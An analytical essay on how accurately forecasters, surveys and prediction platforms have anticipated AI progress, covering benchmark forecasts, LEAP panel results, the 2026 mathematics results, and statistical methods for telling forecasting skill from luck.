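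A bigger reason for doubt is that researchers did badly when Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022. Alexander graded both rounds in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He found that AI did six tasks from the 2016 round earlier than the median forecast and six later. In the 2022 round, it did nine earlier and none later, and eight of those nine fell outside the researchers' 90% range. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and could do five of the tasks, which the median forecasts had put four to ten years away. The researchers also expected AI to need until 2027 to win at top-level poker, which it had already done in 2019.

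Alexander suspects that the researchers named a number of years that sounded right for a problem that is hard but possible. If something happens in 2023, a guess of "six years" is off by one year if made in 2016 and by five if made in 2022. The researchers' predicted dates would have stayed the same between the two surveys if they had been thinking of fixed dates, and slipped by six years if they had only been thinking of a distance. The median slip was three years, so the good score for 2016 probably owes a fair amount to lucky timing.

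Researchers have since moved their median forecast for high-level machine intelligence 19 years earlier. It was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the latest round. Twelve of the 19 years came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which took place before and after the release of ChatGPT.

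### Jacob Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks as of each June from 2022 to 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part on Hypermind, a site that pays forecasters for accuracy. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares their forecasts for June 2022 with the results.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
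|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. This was partly bad luck, because the record on MATH came out on the day the question closed. Hypermind's website also limited how wide a range people could enter. One participant thought a wider range might have covered the MMLU result but very likely would not have covered the MATH result.

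Better-paid forecasters also underestimated progress on MATH. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a group with a good track record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 score. The score in June 2022 was already around the group's 75th percentile for 2026. Steinhardt, an AI researcher himself, says he had expected even less progress than the Hypermind forecasters, and he suspected that most of his colleagues had too.

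He then registered his own forecasts for June 2023 in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, and they were good. The MATH result of 69.6% was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he was slightly too high, and the MMLU result was at the 66th, so he was slightly too low. Metaculus users did about as well, or a little better. The Hypermind forecasters missed MMLU badly for the second year running.

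In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) ranked Metaculus and himself roughly equal first. He ranked the AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament next, then that tournament's superforecasters, and the Hypermind forecasters last.

This ranking covers only two benchmarks, and small decisions about the rules could have changed it. The researchers who set the MATH record also had a version of their model that scored about ten points higher, but it didn't count because they had trained it on data that the rules excluded. If it had counted, Steinhardt's forecasts would probably have been too low on both benchmarks.

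The middle of the ranking is also a little circular. The tournament had asked about 2024, which hadn't happened yet, so Steinhardt compared its participants' forecasts with what Metaculus users were then predicting, although Metaculus was also being ranked. The experts' lead over the superforecasters remained once the results were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that on three benchmarks the experts had given the eventual scores two to three and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters had.

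Some of that lead may have come from following the news. Minerva, the model that raised the MATH record from 7% to 50%, appeared close to the tournament's first deadline, and the superforecasters' early answers suggest many of them hadn't taken it into account.

Steinhardt also changed his mind about experts. He had thought them worse than the Hypermind forecasters in 2022, based on hallway conversations. They did much better when they had to write down numbers with a small amount of money at stake. An expert's casual remarks are therefore poor evidence of how well they would forecast if asked properly.

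### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

Metaculus ran a much broader set of questions, commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy. They covered benchmark scores, computing power, the number of research papers and economic indicators. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had resolved by June 2023.

The forecasts did only modestly well. On Metaculus's version of the log score, where an even spread of probability earns zero, they averaged 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all the site's questions about quantities. About 70% of the forecasts beat the even spread.

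A Metaculus employee objected that this comparison is unfair because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before the answer was known, which is unusual on the site. The objection is reasonable, but Prieto found no strong evidence that accuracy was worse on questions with a longer wait. The AI questions may just have been harder. In an earlier and smaller Metaculus series on AI, a group of top forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.766 on 11 questions about quantities.

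Prieto's most useful finding is that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers, and perhaps slightly overestimated the economic indicators. When Prieto pooled all the questions, these errors cancelled out and the forecasters looked unbiased.

He doubts that all of these measures are good indicators of AI progress. One was a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Most of the questions also resolved before ChatGPT's release or soon after. Still, this result is evidence against the claim that forecasters always underestimate AI. In 2023, nearly all the evidence for that claim concerned test scores.

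### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The largest current record comes from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Since summer 2025 the institute has regularly put new questions to AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. Panellists also give their reasons, so the institute can later check what the most accurate ones were thinking.

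The public usually expects the least progress. Portfolio reports that the public predicted less progress than the experts in 71% of forecasts. For example, the experts' median forecast was that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's was 10%. The experts also disagree widely with each other. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's white paper, attributes about half of the variation in their forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. A median reported as the experts' view is therefore often one that many of them would reject.

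Three of LEAP's questions show how the panel has done so far. The earliest was about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, forecast a top score of 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists expected. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives the actual top scores as 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

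In November and December 2025, the panel forecast the top score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost immediately. That was about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

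The experts' error was smaller than it sounds. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% is five problems and the experts' forecast of 14% is about two. The four best models before GPT-5.2 had solved one each. Todd gives a higher score of 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight problems. The experts were clearly too low on either figure, but one or two lucky solutions can change a score on this benchmark a lot.

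The panel's forecasts for METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes four times out of five, were also too low, although they looked bold at the time. When the institute asked the question on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This exceeded the public's forecast and was 18 minutes short of the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

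Superforecasters were slightly more accurate than the experts here. In the same survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), they also expected the next milestone sooner. Their median year for AI reaching an 80% time horizon of eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. In earlier rounds, when superforecasters and experts disagreed, the experts usually expected more progress.

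The superforecasters seem to have learned more from the past year. LEAP twice asked its panellists how much AI will matter by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are level 7 and electricity is level 8. In the nine months between the two surveys, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 levels, the experts' by 0.20 and the public's by 0.07. This cut the gap between experts and superforecasters from 0.36 to 0.17. Nobody can score those forecasts until 2040, but a ranking of the two groups based on their 2022 forecasts may already be out of date.

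### Benjamin Todd's comparison

In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that experts had done better but had still underestimated it. In his assessment, company leaders were almost the only ones who had overestimated progress, and only slightly. He judged his own forecasts to be better than most, but also too low.

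Besides LEAP's benchmark questions, Todd checks forecasts of revenue and of AI use at work. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even in the *AI 2027* scenario, which Todd considers one of the most accurate forecasts, the largest AI company had only $38 billion in revenue in September 2026, when Anthropic actually had about $65 billion. Most LEAP forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%.

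This is good evidence that most forecasters underestimated progress on these measures. But the "almost everyone" in Todd's headline is too strong, because it leaves out the people who answered AI Digest's survey around the start of 2025, who weren't hard to find. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of that year was 40%, and Epoch AI puts the result at 40.7%. Most LEAP panellists, answering months later, expected less than that for the end of 2026. The AI Digest group probably followed AI closely, since they chose to fill in a survey on a website about it, and their forecasts for other benchmarks were too low.

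Todd graded himself candidly but a little early. Of the five forecasts he counts, three were inside his range and two (FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro) were much too low. Two of the three successes, on the time horizon and on revenue, weren't due until the end of December.

The superforecasters may prove more accurate than Todd on revenue. They forecast $90 billion for the end of 2026, while Todd's median was $225 billion, though he calls this "frontier revenue" and may be including more companies than OpenAI and Anthropic. If both forecasts refer to the same total and it ends the year below about $142 billion, the superforecasters will have been closer in proportion. Todd says revenue is the one forecast on which he may have been too optimistic.

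The choice of measures matters more than any single grade. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon all rise when the same models get better at reasoning, so a forecaster who underestimated one was likely to underestimate all three. LEAP also covers robots, hiring and data centre construction, but none of Todd's five forecasts does. He mentions that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, but this doesn't help to distinguish the groups because nearly everyone got it right. Someone who had expected everything to go faster would do very well on Todd's five questions and badly on the economy. Prieto's results from 2023 had the same pattern.

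Todd's favourable verdict on company leaders has the weakest support. Leaders rarely gave probabilities, so their accuracy can't be compared directly with that of LEAP's panel. Todd's rule of thumb is that what leaders predicted would happen in six months took six to 18. At the upper end, that is three times as long as predicted, which is a substantial error. Amodei's prediction about AI writing 90% of code, for example, had not come true by the date he gave.

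Forecasts that were too slow sometimes had larger errors. In 2025, Todd himself forecast that FrontierMath scores would reach 97% in 2030, about five years later, but they reached 94% in little more than one year. On that benchmark, a leader who was three times too fast would have done better than he did. But the leaders' most important predictions are about superhuman AI in the next few years, and the great majority of LEAP's forecasts fall far short of them, according to its white paper. Whether those predictions come true will be better evidence of which group was right than anything Todd could grade in October.

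### Mathematics, the largest miss

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for how fluids move. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, among the most famous in mathematics. Thousands of AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026). In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved another of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Hardly anyone had forecast either result for 2026.

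| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | Median about 2054 |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially helps to | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Todd | AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem | 7% by the end of 2027 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 2040s |
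| Terence Tao, October 2026 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | "maybe 2050" |
| Metaculus users, a week before the proof | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 2035 |

The researchers' median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem was 28 years too late. It comes from the latest round of Grace's survey, which AI Impacts published as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It also conflicts with the same survey's median for when machines would do every task better than people. That median was 2042, 12 years earlier, although "every task" includes proving theorems. Medians on separate questions don't have to agree exactly, but a gap like this suggests that many respondents answered each question on its own, without a consistent picture of how AI would develop.

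The sample may explain some of the error. About 10% of the researchers who received an invitation replied. Portfolio reports that the survey probably had too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences that AI Impacts drew its list from. Sarma and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, though the forecast dates were decades too late even if that happened here.

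In 2016, researchers expected that AI would not prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal until 2066. By 2022, they had moved their forecast up to 2037, which was still more than a decade too late.

LEAP's experts did better than the researchers in Grace's survey, but not well. The median expert gave the largest surprise of the period a 10% chance of happening by 2027, for a Brier score of 0.81. Todd was slightly more sceptical at 7%, for a score of 0.86, although he had expected more progress than most panellists on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro.

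Events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so this failure alone doesn't prove that the experts were overconfident. But it counts heavily in favour of forecasters who gave the event a higher chance. A quarter of LEAP's experts had put the chance of it happening by 2030 at 50% or higher, which can't be seen from the median.

The forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis are harder to excuse, because the forecasters had recent evidence. AI had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, in May, and the Navier–Stokes result followed in September. By October, as Todd notes, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists the unit distance, Navier–Stokes and Riemann results as the prominent examples of what AI did for mathematics in 2026. Metaculus users responded to the earlier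 results by moving their Riemann forecast from the 2040s to 2035 between July and November, but that was still about nine years too late.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so the date they really expected in November was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though not close to 2026. Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, said only 35 days before the announcement that the Riemann hypothesis needed "something beyond current AI", so a stale forecast can't explain his error. Claude did no better. When asked for the chance that an effort of this kind would succeed within about 40 days, it answered 0.05% and warned that anything above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated.

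A few people expected something like this. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with predicting AI's progress in mathematics in July 2025, a forecast that Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". In December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt, at even odds, that someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026, and won $200. His forecast deserves credit because it had a date and money behind it and went against nearly all expert opinion. A social media user called Myk came even closer, naming 21 November 2026 in a post from July. But in the same post, Gödel's theorem is disproved the following February, so the post is better read as a story than as a forecast.

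Some bettors then went too far the other way. In the week of the Riemann proof, the odds on a real-money market that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. P versus NP is another Millennium Prize Problem, about whether every problem whose answer is quick to check is also quick to solve. Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction, partly because he thinks 5% was already too low. He also considers the market's 16% chance of a verified solution in the remaining 37 days of 2026 too high.

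## Telling skill from luck in a short record

Matt Schwartz won his bet on the Riemann hypothesis against nearly all expert opinion, but one win can't show whether he understood something the experts had missed or got lucky. Skill in forecasting is accuracy that would repeat on new questions. Most public records of AI forecasts are too short to give much evidence of it, and they tend to look better than they should because people usually hear about a forecaster after a success.

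### How many questions it takes

Suppose that events of some kind happen 70% of the time. David gives each one a 70% chance, and Emma, who knows nothing about the subject, gives each one 50%. When an event happens, David's log score beats Emma's by ln(0.7/0.5), or 0.336. When it doesn't, he loses ln(0.5/0.3), or 0.511. His average gain per question, in units called nats, is

0.7 × 0.336 − 0.3 × 0.511 = 0.082.

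The likelihood ratio is the probability David gave to everything that happened, divided by the probability Emma gave to it. Its logarithm is David's total lead in log score. A ratio of 20 to 1 requires a lead of ln 20, or about 3 nats, which takes about 36 independent questions if Emma says 50% on each. If she says 60%, David gains only 0.022 nats a question and needs about 140 questions.

Those are averages, and David can be unlucky. After 36 questions there is still a 9% chance that Emma has the better score, even though she said 50% every time.

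Large disagreements take far fewer questions to settle. If David says 90%, Emma says 10% and the events happen 90% of the time, two questions are usually enough to show that David is the better forecaster. A short record can show that someone was badly wrong, but it can't rank people who roughly agree. Todd graded himself on only five forecasts, and Steinhardt's ranking of forecasting groups used only two benchmarks. Spicer's 35 claims from Kokotajlo's scenario are nearly as many as David's 36, but they had no probabilities and many depended on each other.

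The Brier score is just as noisy. MacKay imagines a forecaster who is always ten percentage points off, competing on coin-flip questions against someone who knows the true probabilities. The worse forecaster still has a 16% chance of winning over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. MacKay applies the same reasoning to his department's 2010 World Cup forecasting tournament, which he won by 0.002 points over 64 matches, against a colleague who had copied the bookmakers' odds. By his rule of thumb, a convincing margin would have been about 0.02, so he concludes that he was probably lucky.

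### Ten benchmarks can be worth two

The count of 36 assumes independent questions. AI benchmarks aren't independent, because one better model raises many scores at once. If the results of *n* questions all have the same correlation *r* with each other, they carry as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent questions. The reason is that averaging cancels out the luck that is specific to each question but leaves the luck that all of them share.

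If each pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.5, ten benchmarks are worth 1.8 independent questions. A hundred are worth 1.98, and adding more can never bring the total above two. The 0.5 is an assumption, and the real figure surely differs from pair to pair. Even a correlation of 0.02 would raise the number of questions David needs from 36 to 126.

Someone who always expects fast progress looks skilled in a fast year, and someone who always expects slow progress looks skilled in a slow one, even if neither knows anything about any particular benchmark. Suppose an optimist gives each of ten benchmarks a 70% chance of passing some threshold, and a pessimist gives each 30%. If nine pass, the optimist's Brier score is 0.13 and the pessimist's is 0.45. If only one passes, the scores are reversed.

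Results from separate years are better evidence. Benchmark scores rose faster than most forecasters expected in 2022 and again in 2025 and 2026, so a consistent optimist has been right several times. But the same optimist would have done badly on the questions about computing power and numbers of papers that Prieto analysed in 2023, because even the ordinary forecasts were too high.

### The forecasters people hear about

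If 1,000 people each make ten yes-or-no predictions by flipping a coin, about one of them will get all ten right, since the chance of doing so is 1 in 1,024, and that person will get the press attention.

Now suppose ten of the thousand have real skill and are right 80% of the time. About one of those ten will also get a perfect score. So someone with ten out of ten has only about an even chance of being skilled, and people with perfect scores will get their eleventh prediction right about 66% of the time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. People with very good results usually do less well next time, because part of the result was luck.

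Skill is also hard to tell from luck in large tournaments. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated 300 contestants answering 100 questions, with typical errors ranging from zero to 30 percentage points. The most likely winner was around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won. The very best all gave nearly the true probabilities, so their scores were nearly the same. Weaker contestants gave forecasts further above or below the true probabilities, and a few of them happened to err in the right direction on most questions. When Aldous made everyone less accurate, the better forecasters won more often, though still less often than one might guess.

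Aldous assumed that contestants make independent errors. Real contestants read the same news and tend to be wrong together, as he acknowledges, so the effect is probably weaker in practice. But luck matters more when there are fewer questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) argues that if prizes go to the top three of 200 forecasters on ten questions, the winners might owe their places as much to luck as to skill.

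Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme event may be a sign of poor judgement. They base this on a formal model, two laboratory experiments and real professional forecasts. Extreme events are rare, so people who use all the available information seldom predict them, while people who overreact to a few signals predict them often and are occasionally right. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* gives the example of Sohn, a celebrated forecaster who had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two periods before his success.

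The extreme case is a commentator who repeats one prediction until it comes true. If an event has a 5% chance of happening each year, someone who gives it a 90% chance every January will be right about once in 20 years and can then say he predicted it. His average Brier score will be 0.77. A forecaster who says 5% every year can't claim to have predicted the event, but will have a much better average score of 0.05.

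Denrell and Fang's argument is weaker in a field where extreme events have become common, as happened in AI and mathematics during 2026. It also applies mainly when we know little about a forecaster beyond one success. Schwartz's other bets, if he made any, would be a better guide to his skill than the one he won.

### Evidence that skill lasts

Some forecasters are better than others year after year. The best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which won a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers forecast hundreds of geopolitical events, and the project called the top 2% superforecasters. About 70% of them kept that status the following year, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. If the rankings had been pure luck, only about 2% would have kept it. Across all the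 forecasters, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was 0.65.

Skill is hard to see in a single forecast but much easier to see over a season. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the project's data and found correlations of 0.72, 0.68 and 0.71 between forecasters' accuracy in one season and the next. A forecaster's accuracy in the previous season had a correlation of only about 0.13 with how well a single forecast did.

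The seasonal correlations somewhat overstate how consistent forecasters' skill is, though, because Karvetski and colleagues multiplied each forecaster's accuracy by the share of the season's questions they answered. Someone who is slightly better than average and answers everything will therefore rank high every season. The correlations partly reflect diligence, which is useful but isn't the same as good judgement about any given question.

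The superforecasters' record is also harder to interpret because the project put them into elite teams after picking them. The project's paper *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they defied regression to the mean two years in a row. That is a little better than we'd expect from skill alone, because with a year-to-year correlation of 0.65, people two standard deviations above average in one year should be about 1.3 above it in the next. If the superforecasters didn't slip as a group, working with other strong forecasters probably made up the difference.

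Aldous also questions whether doing well in one tournament is enough evidence of ability to justify picking the top performers each year. His simulations are a good reason to distrust the exact order of the top few, but a much weaker objection to the 70% figure, because luck in a single year can't produce it.

Other data add little. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) compares the top and bottom 500 forecasters on the public site Good Judgment Open and finds a gap that lasts for years. But the ranking seems to be based on scores from those same years, which would create some of the gap by itself. By contrast, *Human judgement forecasting tournaments*, a study of public health practitioners in England during the COVID-19 pandemic, found minimal correlation between two rounds. Only nine people took part in both, so a correlation would have to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant.

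So skill persists when people answer about a hundred short-range questions a year. Hardly anyone has a record like that on AI, and the most important AI forecasts extend much further ahead than the project's questions, which covered at most a few years.

A forecaster's written reasons can partly make up for a short record. Karvetski and colleagues had a language model check more than 55,000 explanations for 60 patterns of reasoning, such as using past frequencies or oversimplifying. For a single forecast, the resulting score predicted accuracy slightly better than the forecaster's previous season did, with a correlation of 0.16. It was better at spotting weak forecasters than the best ones. Human readers strongly preferred longer explanations, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy.

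### Shane Legg and Ray Kurzweil

Since about 1999, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ray Kurzweil have both expected human-level AI in the 2020s. If it arrives by 2029, many people will call them prophets.

Legg's forecast was more precise than Kurzweil's. At the end of 2009, Legg wrote in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He gave 2025 as the most likely year, 2028 as the average and 2018 to 2036 as the 90% range. In 1999 Kurzweil named 2029, according to TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, and he has kept to that date. In an email that Marcus (2024) published in *Clarification from Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil defined AGI as AI that can perform any cognitive task an educated human can.

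Their credit depends on whom they are compared with. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* lists a survey from a January 2011 conference, whose participants gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. That is 1.25% a year if spread evenly over 40 years. Legg's 90% over 19 years averages 4.7% a year. If human-level AI arrives in 2028, Legg will have given that year about four times as much probability as the survey participants did. That would favor Legg over them about as strongly as 17 questions favor David over Emma.

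Legg also took a large risk. He gave about a 5% chance that human-level AI would not arrive by the end of 2036, compared with about 67% in the survey. If it hasn't arrived by then, the likelihood ratio will be about 13 to 1 against him. In the comments under Legg's post, Carl Shulman asked how he could be 90% sure of such a narrow window when other people with similar knowledge disagreed. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AI had roughly similar estimates, though he admitted that this was quite likely a biased sample.

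Kurzweil's prediction can be compared with the views of experts at a conference that Stanford held in 2000 to discuss it. By his account, in LifeArchitect's *Ray Kurzweil*, about 80% of the several hundred experts there agreed that AGI would come but thought it would take a hundred years. If that means they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2100, again spread evenly over the years, they gave it about a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2029. Kurzweil never attached a probability to his date, so his likelihood ratio depends on how sure he was. It would be a little over 3 if he was 50% sure and 6 if he was 90% sure.

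Kurzweil would get almost no credit when compared with other futurists. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* collects 65 public predictions of human-level AI. The median date among futurists was 2031 for predictions made before 2000 and 2030 for later ones. Among researchers working specifically on AGI, it was 2033. These groups are small, and Kurzweil may well be in one of them, but a date around 2030 was not unusual. Someone whose median was 2031 gave nearly 50% to arrival by 2029, so Kurzweil's ratio against that person is at most about two. Tim Tyler pointed out in a comment under Legg's post that his own 2008 estimate matched Legg's to the year.

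With so many dates on record, some were bound to be close. If each of the 65 predictions had a 1 in 20 chance of landing within a year or so of the right date, about three would. In *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong (2012) found that over a third of 95 timelines from an earlier version of the same collection put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. The predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Herbert Simon expected machines that could do any human work by 1985, I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Hans Moravec named 2010. If people always predict AI in about 20 years, those who make that prediction 20 years before it arrives will be right.

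Legg and Kurzweil are better than that stereotype in one respect, because they kept their dates fixed, which let everyone check them. But a date repeated for 25 years is still only one forecast. They deserve most of the credit for the early versions, when few experts agreed with them. By mid-2026 Metaculus users expected "weakly general" AI before 2029, so predicting that year is no longer bold.

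Their reasons are worth checking separately from their dates, since someone can be right about the date for the wrong reason. Both men relied heavily on the growth of computing power. Legg predicted supercomputers capable of about 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020, and in 2022 Frontier became the first to reach that speed on the standard test. He also thought that learning algorithms would take over the role of the brain's cortex within about ten years. That was a good guess about the direction, but the methods he listed weren't the ones behind today's language models. Kurzweil expected the breakthrough to come from reverse-engineering the human brain, as *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) describes. Developers didn't build current AI systems that way, so an arrival in 2029 would support his argument about computing much more than his account of how machines would learn to think.

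Kurzweil's other predictions give further reason for caution. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, assessors judged only 12% of his predictions for 2019 plainly true and 52% plainly false. Many of the failures were about virtual reality, which may have little to do with AGI. But he has made well over a hundred dated predictions, and it would be wrong to judge him only by the most famous one.

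People may also disagree about whether either man was right. In 2009 Legg predicted that sceptics would deny AGI had arrived when it did. In September 2026, after executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had claimed that it had arrived, Legg himself called this premature, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. He now forecasts "minimal AGI", an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. In November he raised his probability of reaching it before 2028 from 50% to 65%, as Inc. Russia reported. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he expected full AGI, which includes feats such as inventing new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI. Kurzweil's standard, "any cognitive task an educated human can", seems to fall between the two. A system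 released in 2028 could therefore fulfil Legg's forecast but not Kurzweil's.

Kurzweil has one forecast with written rules. He bet Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires it to be mistaken for a human in conversation. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the terms, and the stakes are $20,000. When a chatbot called Eugene Goostman supposedly passed a Turing test in 2014, Kurzweil tried the chatbot, found it lacking and didn't claim the money. In one snapshot of Barnett's (2020) question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Metaculus users gave him an 85% chance of winning.

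If human-level AI arrives by 2029, Legg and Kurzweil will deserve real credit for expecting it within a few decades when many experts expected it to take a century, but very little for the exact year.

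## Whether being right about one question makes a forecaster right about another

Scott Alexander began his introduction to the *AI 2027* scenario on Astral Codex Ten with how well Daniel Kokotajlo had done in "What 2026 looks like". This is a natural way to recommend a forecaster, because if Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots and agents in 2021, perhaps people should listen when he writes about AI taking over the world. Many people similarly trust company leaders who go from predicting what their next model will do to predicting mass unemployment.

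This reasoning uses a track record on graded forecasts, mostly for a few years ahead, to judge alarming forecasts about a much more distant future. It also applies that record to other subjects, although someone can understand how AI models improve without understanding elections, labour markets or wars.

### From 2025 to 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament partly to find out whether people who forecast well over a few years hold particular views about the long run. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some of the 172 questions would be settled within three years, and others were about catastrophes by 2100. The institute rewarded participants for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Participants last changed their forecasts on 31 October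 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

Two of the organisers had already warned, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), that tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback comes slowly and good short-term proxies for the long-run outcomes are hard to find.

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

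| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the mathematics Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, though not well. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

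Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. This is some evidence that skill carries over between subjects, because the superforecasters had earned their title mostly on geopolitics and still matched specialists in the specialists' own fields. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, at about the tournament's 3rd percentile. But despite their general skill, the superforecasters did poorly on the AI questions.

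The typical participant also did not beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the current trend continues". Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. Forecasters therefore scored well in this tournament largely by expecting little to change, which hurt them on the AI questions.

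### What a correlation near zero can show

The institute then compared people's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

If there were no real link, a sample of 169 people would still produce correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction by chance. A correlation as strong as 0.4 would almost certainly have shown up. So neither people who fear an AI catastrophe nor people who dismiss it can claim that the tournament's best forecasters agreed with them.

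A weaker link could have gone undetected, because 38 questions measure skill imprecisely. If people's scores on these questions correlated at only 0.25 with their scores on another 38 of the same kind, that much noise would halve the observed correlation between skill and long-term views. A true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, which a study of this size would miss about half the time.

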